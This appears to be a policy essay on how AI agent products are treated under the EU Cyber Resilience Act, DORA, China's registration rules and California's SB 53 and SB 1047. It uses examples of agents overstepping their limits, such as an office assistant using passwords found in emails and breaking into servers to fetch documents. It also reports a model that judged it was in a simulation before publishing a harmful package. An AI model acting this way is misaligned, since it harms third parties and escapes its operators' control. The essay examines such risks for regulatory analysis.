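The news app's maker remains responsible for the browser. Under Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker must assess the security risks of the whole app and exercise due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise the app's security. According to the recitals, this can include checking whether a component carries the CE marking (its maker's sign that it meets EU rules), whether it gets regular security updates, and whether a public database lists any flaws in it. Riskier components may need extra tests.

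If the maker finds a flaw in the browser, it must deal with the flaw in its own app, tell the browser's developer, and share any fix it has written. These duties last for the support period, which is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time.

Under the European Commission's draft, a maker can't transfer responsibility for a risk to its users or suppliers, or leave a risk untreated because treatment costs too much. If no safeguard is good enough, the maker may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the product's purpose. Suppose the maker of the office assistant couldn't stop it from trying passwords it found in emails. Under a similar rule, the company might have to remove the assistant's ability to run programs, and it couldn't shift responsibility to the model's developer.

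The EU's lawmakers thus accepted that a bad component can make a product unsafe and required every maker to check for this risk, but they did not put the product in the component's category. The AI Act has no similar duty for products outside the high-risk list.

The Cyber Resilience Act also weakens the claim that any such duty would be too much for small companies, since it applies to ordinary connected software, even from a firm with twenty employees. How well small firms cope will become clear only after December 2027.

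### AI products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act also applies to some AI products directly, depending on where their software runs. According to Orrick, a product is in scope if users download, install or otherwise receive it and run it on their own systems, while software they only access remotely is usually out of scope. The coding agent that updates laptops probably needs a program on each laptop, so it would come under the Act, but an office assistant that accountants open in a web browser probably would not.

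The NIS 2 Directive covers cloud services instead, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies. The twenty-person company would therefore probably fall outside both laws, unless it also offered a desktop version of its assistant.

Both products call a model that runs on the developer's machines. The Commission's draft treats a finished cloud service of this kind much like a third-party component. The maker has to assess the risks of relying on it, build safeguards into its own product and check the supplier, for instance by putting security guarantees in the contract. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission Publishes Implementation Guidance* reports that the final guidance also distinguishes a maker's own remote processing from outside components that need due diligence.

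The draft's treatment of cloud services suits AI models badly. A major change in a supplier's cloud service does not count as a substantial modification of the product, so the product needs no new conformity assessment. This is reasonable for a storage service, but a new model behind the same API can change what an agent does. The UK's AI Security Institute learned this when it gave newer models the open internet access it had accepted for older ones. The maker must still keep its own risk assessment up to date, so it would have to reconsider the assistant's permissions, but no outsider would have to check its conclusions.

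The coding agent might even be an important product. One of the criteria in Article 7(2) is a function that could disrupt, control or damage a large number of other products, and an agent that controls ten million laptops seems to meet it. However, that is a criterion for adding categories to the list, and the agent must also fit a listed category. The closest is probably network management systems, which monitor devices such as workstations and control their "network operations and configuration". It is unclear whether installing an update counts as configuration.

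The list mentions AI agents in its browser category, which includes browsers "with AI agent integration". JD Supra's *New EU Regulation Clarifies Cybersecurity Rules for IoT Devices* describes another category that covers only smart home assistants, though its products respond to spoken or written requests much as a general AI assistant does. In each case, a product's status depends on its function, so an update agent has the same status whether it runs on a frontier model or a small one.

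Much of the Act protects products from attackers, so it is less useful when a product attacks someone. It requires makers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices and networks, but an assistant could break into a supplier's server and copy an invoice without disrupting the server.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). Makers must now report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first notice within 24 hours. If an attacker exploited a flaw in the coding agent to take it over, its builder would have to tell the authorities, even though the AI Act doesn't require such a report. The reporting system is less than a month old, so it's too soon to tell whether it works, and the duties that might prevent the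 attack don't apply yet.

### How far a model resembles a browser

*AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the Cyber Resilience Act as adding duties for companies that build agents. Using the Act's component rule as a guide to systemic risk goes further than the paper does, and whether that works depends on how similar a general-purpose model is to a browser or a firewall.

An ordinary component does a limited number of things, and engineers can often describe its flaws precisely, for example that one version mishandles a certain kind of input and the next version fixes it. A general-purpose model gives a product open-ended abilities, some of which the model's developer may not have discovered. Before Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package, it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A database of known flaws is unlikely to list a tendency like this, and a good record of security updates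 would not reveal it.

The core-functionality rule also assumes that a product's main purpose is a good guide to the damage it could do. This holds for the restaurant-booking assistant, whose only tool reserves tables, but less so for the office assistant, which is meant for paperwork but can also run programs. The office assistant might, for example, break into a newspaper's archive to get a missing article, which a browser inside a news app would not do on its own.

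The duty to assess the finished product carries over much better. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that the basic task for an agent's provider is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The booking company could write one in a few minutes. The office assistant's inventory would show that the product can send almost anything to another company's server, which its maker may never have considered. The paper also discusses enforcing limits on an agent's privileges from outside the model. A small company can check such limits fairly well without understanding how the model works.

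### Banks and their suppliers

DORA deals with a different problem, the dependence of many banks on the same few technology companies. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company providing services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a supplier, but only those the authorities consider critical come under EU-level oversight. A developer that sells a bank API access to its model would seem to be a supplier.

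ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three supervisory authorities for finance choose critical technology suppliers. Financial companies keep registers of their technology contracts, which the authorities use to find out which companies depend on which suppliers. They then consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions, and how easily its customers could replace it. The supplier can respond before the authorities decide.

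HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* counts 19 companies on the first list, of 18 November 2025:

- **Cloud and business software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.
- **IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
- **Networks and data centres:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange.
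- **Financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk.

None of them is primarily an AI developer, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to frontier models through their clouds.

A bank's own duties depend on what it uses a supplier for, not on whether the supplier is on this list. Suppose a bank buys access to the same model under two contracts, one for writing the canteen menu and one for deciding which payments to block as possible fraud. Both contracts go into the register. The fraud check probably supports a critical or important function, so the bank must also secure stricter terms for that contract, such as inspection rights, and prepare an exit plan, which it doesn't need for the menu contract.

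This is close to the result that a graduated rule for AI products would produce. DORA's registers could also be a useful example for addressing the danger that many products fail together because they share a model. Because customers supply the information, a similar register could include companies that run downloaded weights, even though the model's developer can't count them. Requiring a register from every firm that uses AI would be excessive, but hospitals, energy companies and banks could reasonably record which model each of their essential systems uses.

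Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025) notes that some suppliers missing from the first list arguably meet the criteria, and that there was another global outage on the day the list was published. The authorities might reach some of the missing companies by examining how the designated suppliers use subcontractors. An AI model will often be in a similar position, because the bank buys a product from a software company that buys access to the model from its developer.

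ESMA has announced examinations of the designated suppliers, but the oversight is less than a year old and the list alone doesn't show that the financial system has become more resilient.

The analogy with AI works well for outages but poorly for misbehaviour. When a cloud supplier fails, its service usually stops or someone steals data from it. An AI agent, unlike a cloud service, might pick up a password and use it to finish a job. An exit plan would help a bank whose model became unavailable, but it would not prevent an agent from attacking a third party while everything appeared to be working. Banks and insurers also had supervisors and compliance departments long before DORA, while the restaurant-booking company has neither.

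### Registration in China

China comes closest to a rule triggered by the component, but using an approved model reduces the duties. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In a January 2025 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, described a lighter procedure for applications that directly call an already filed model, through an API or otherwise. Providers of these applications must register with the regulator's local offices and tell users which filed model the application uses and its filing number.

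The same notice counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications by the end of 2024. Both numbers have presumably grown considerably since then.

This reasoning is almost the reverse of the inheritance argument, because it holds that a product needs less scrutiny once the authorities have examined the model it calls. That makes sense for the content of answers, the filing's main concern. A model that avoids a forbidden subject in one application will probably avoid it in the next, unless the builder changes the model or finds instructions that get around its training. The reasoning doesn't work for permissions, because testing a model's answers can't show whether a particular company should let it install code on ten million laptops.

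Registration does give the authorities a record that the EU's AI Office lacks, showing which public applications depend on which model. If a filed model turned out to have a serious fault, they would know which applications to check first. But 105 was a small number for a country with so many software companies. Many applications may have fallen outside the rules, and others may not have registered. The counts show that some companies use the procedure, but not whether their products are safer as a result.

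### Where American state laws stop

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Their duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework (law summarised in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

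A company that builds a product on someone else's frontier model has no duties under SB 53. Light fine-tuning doesn't change this, because the duties depend on how much computing power the company itself uses. New York's RAISE Act, which has yet to take effect, likewise applies to large developers, not their customers.

Extending SB 53 to the office assistant would do little about the break-in over the missing invoice. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Schwab and colleagues, citing Gomez and others' comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, also report that SB 53 has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count, and no duty to report near misses. If a thousand office assistants built on one model each broke into one server, California's authorities might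 receive no reports.

SB 1047 would have gone further, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, together with their "derivatives". These included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies "combined with other software". An agent built on a covered model would seem to fit the last description. The bill therefore covered risks that a product inherits from its model, much as the inheritance argument does, but kept most of the responsibility with the model's developer. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing critical harm.

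A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken over as developer only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the compute threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third test. The third company in the earlier example, which fine-tuned its copy on accountants' letters, would have been far below this threshold too.

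Making developers responsible for derivatives would have given them a reason to find out what their customers were building. The bill made some allowance for developers that publish their weights, because its requirement that developers be able to shut down derivatives covered only those they controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and so would have applied strict standards to even basic functions. Essentially the same objection arises with the booking assistant. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and Hacker and Holweg later argued the same about agents built on such models.

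His objections are weaker against a rule that considers both the model and what the product can do. Because of the veto, no one could find out whether developers would have checked their customers' products or just written stricter terms of service.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Some governments regulate AI products partly because no model developer is based in their jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. The duties that did apply fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and companies that were already supervised. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions were nearly four times more likely to concern what someone does with a system than what the system can do.

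These figures leave out the United States and China, and they don't show how many of the downstream rules depend on the model inside a product. They do suggest that governments can place duties on users and sellers of AI products without first deciding whether those products inherited anything from the models inside them.

Schwab and colleagues nevertheless accept part of the inheritance argument. They write that a model acquires its capabilities in training, that every system built on it inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. This leads them to ask whether models need separate legal duties. The same premise can therefore support regulating the model as easily as regulating the product.

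Anton Leicht thinks that countries without frontier developers can achieve more by governing how companies deploy models, and he considers the EU's enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If he is right, and the AI Office can't make American developers comply with Article 55, the EU would have a stronger reason to check products sold in Europe. That reason would hold even for a product that adds no risk of its own, because its seller might be the only company in the chain that European authorities could hold to account.
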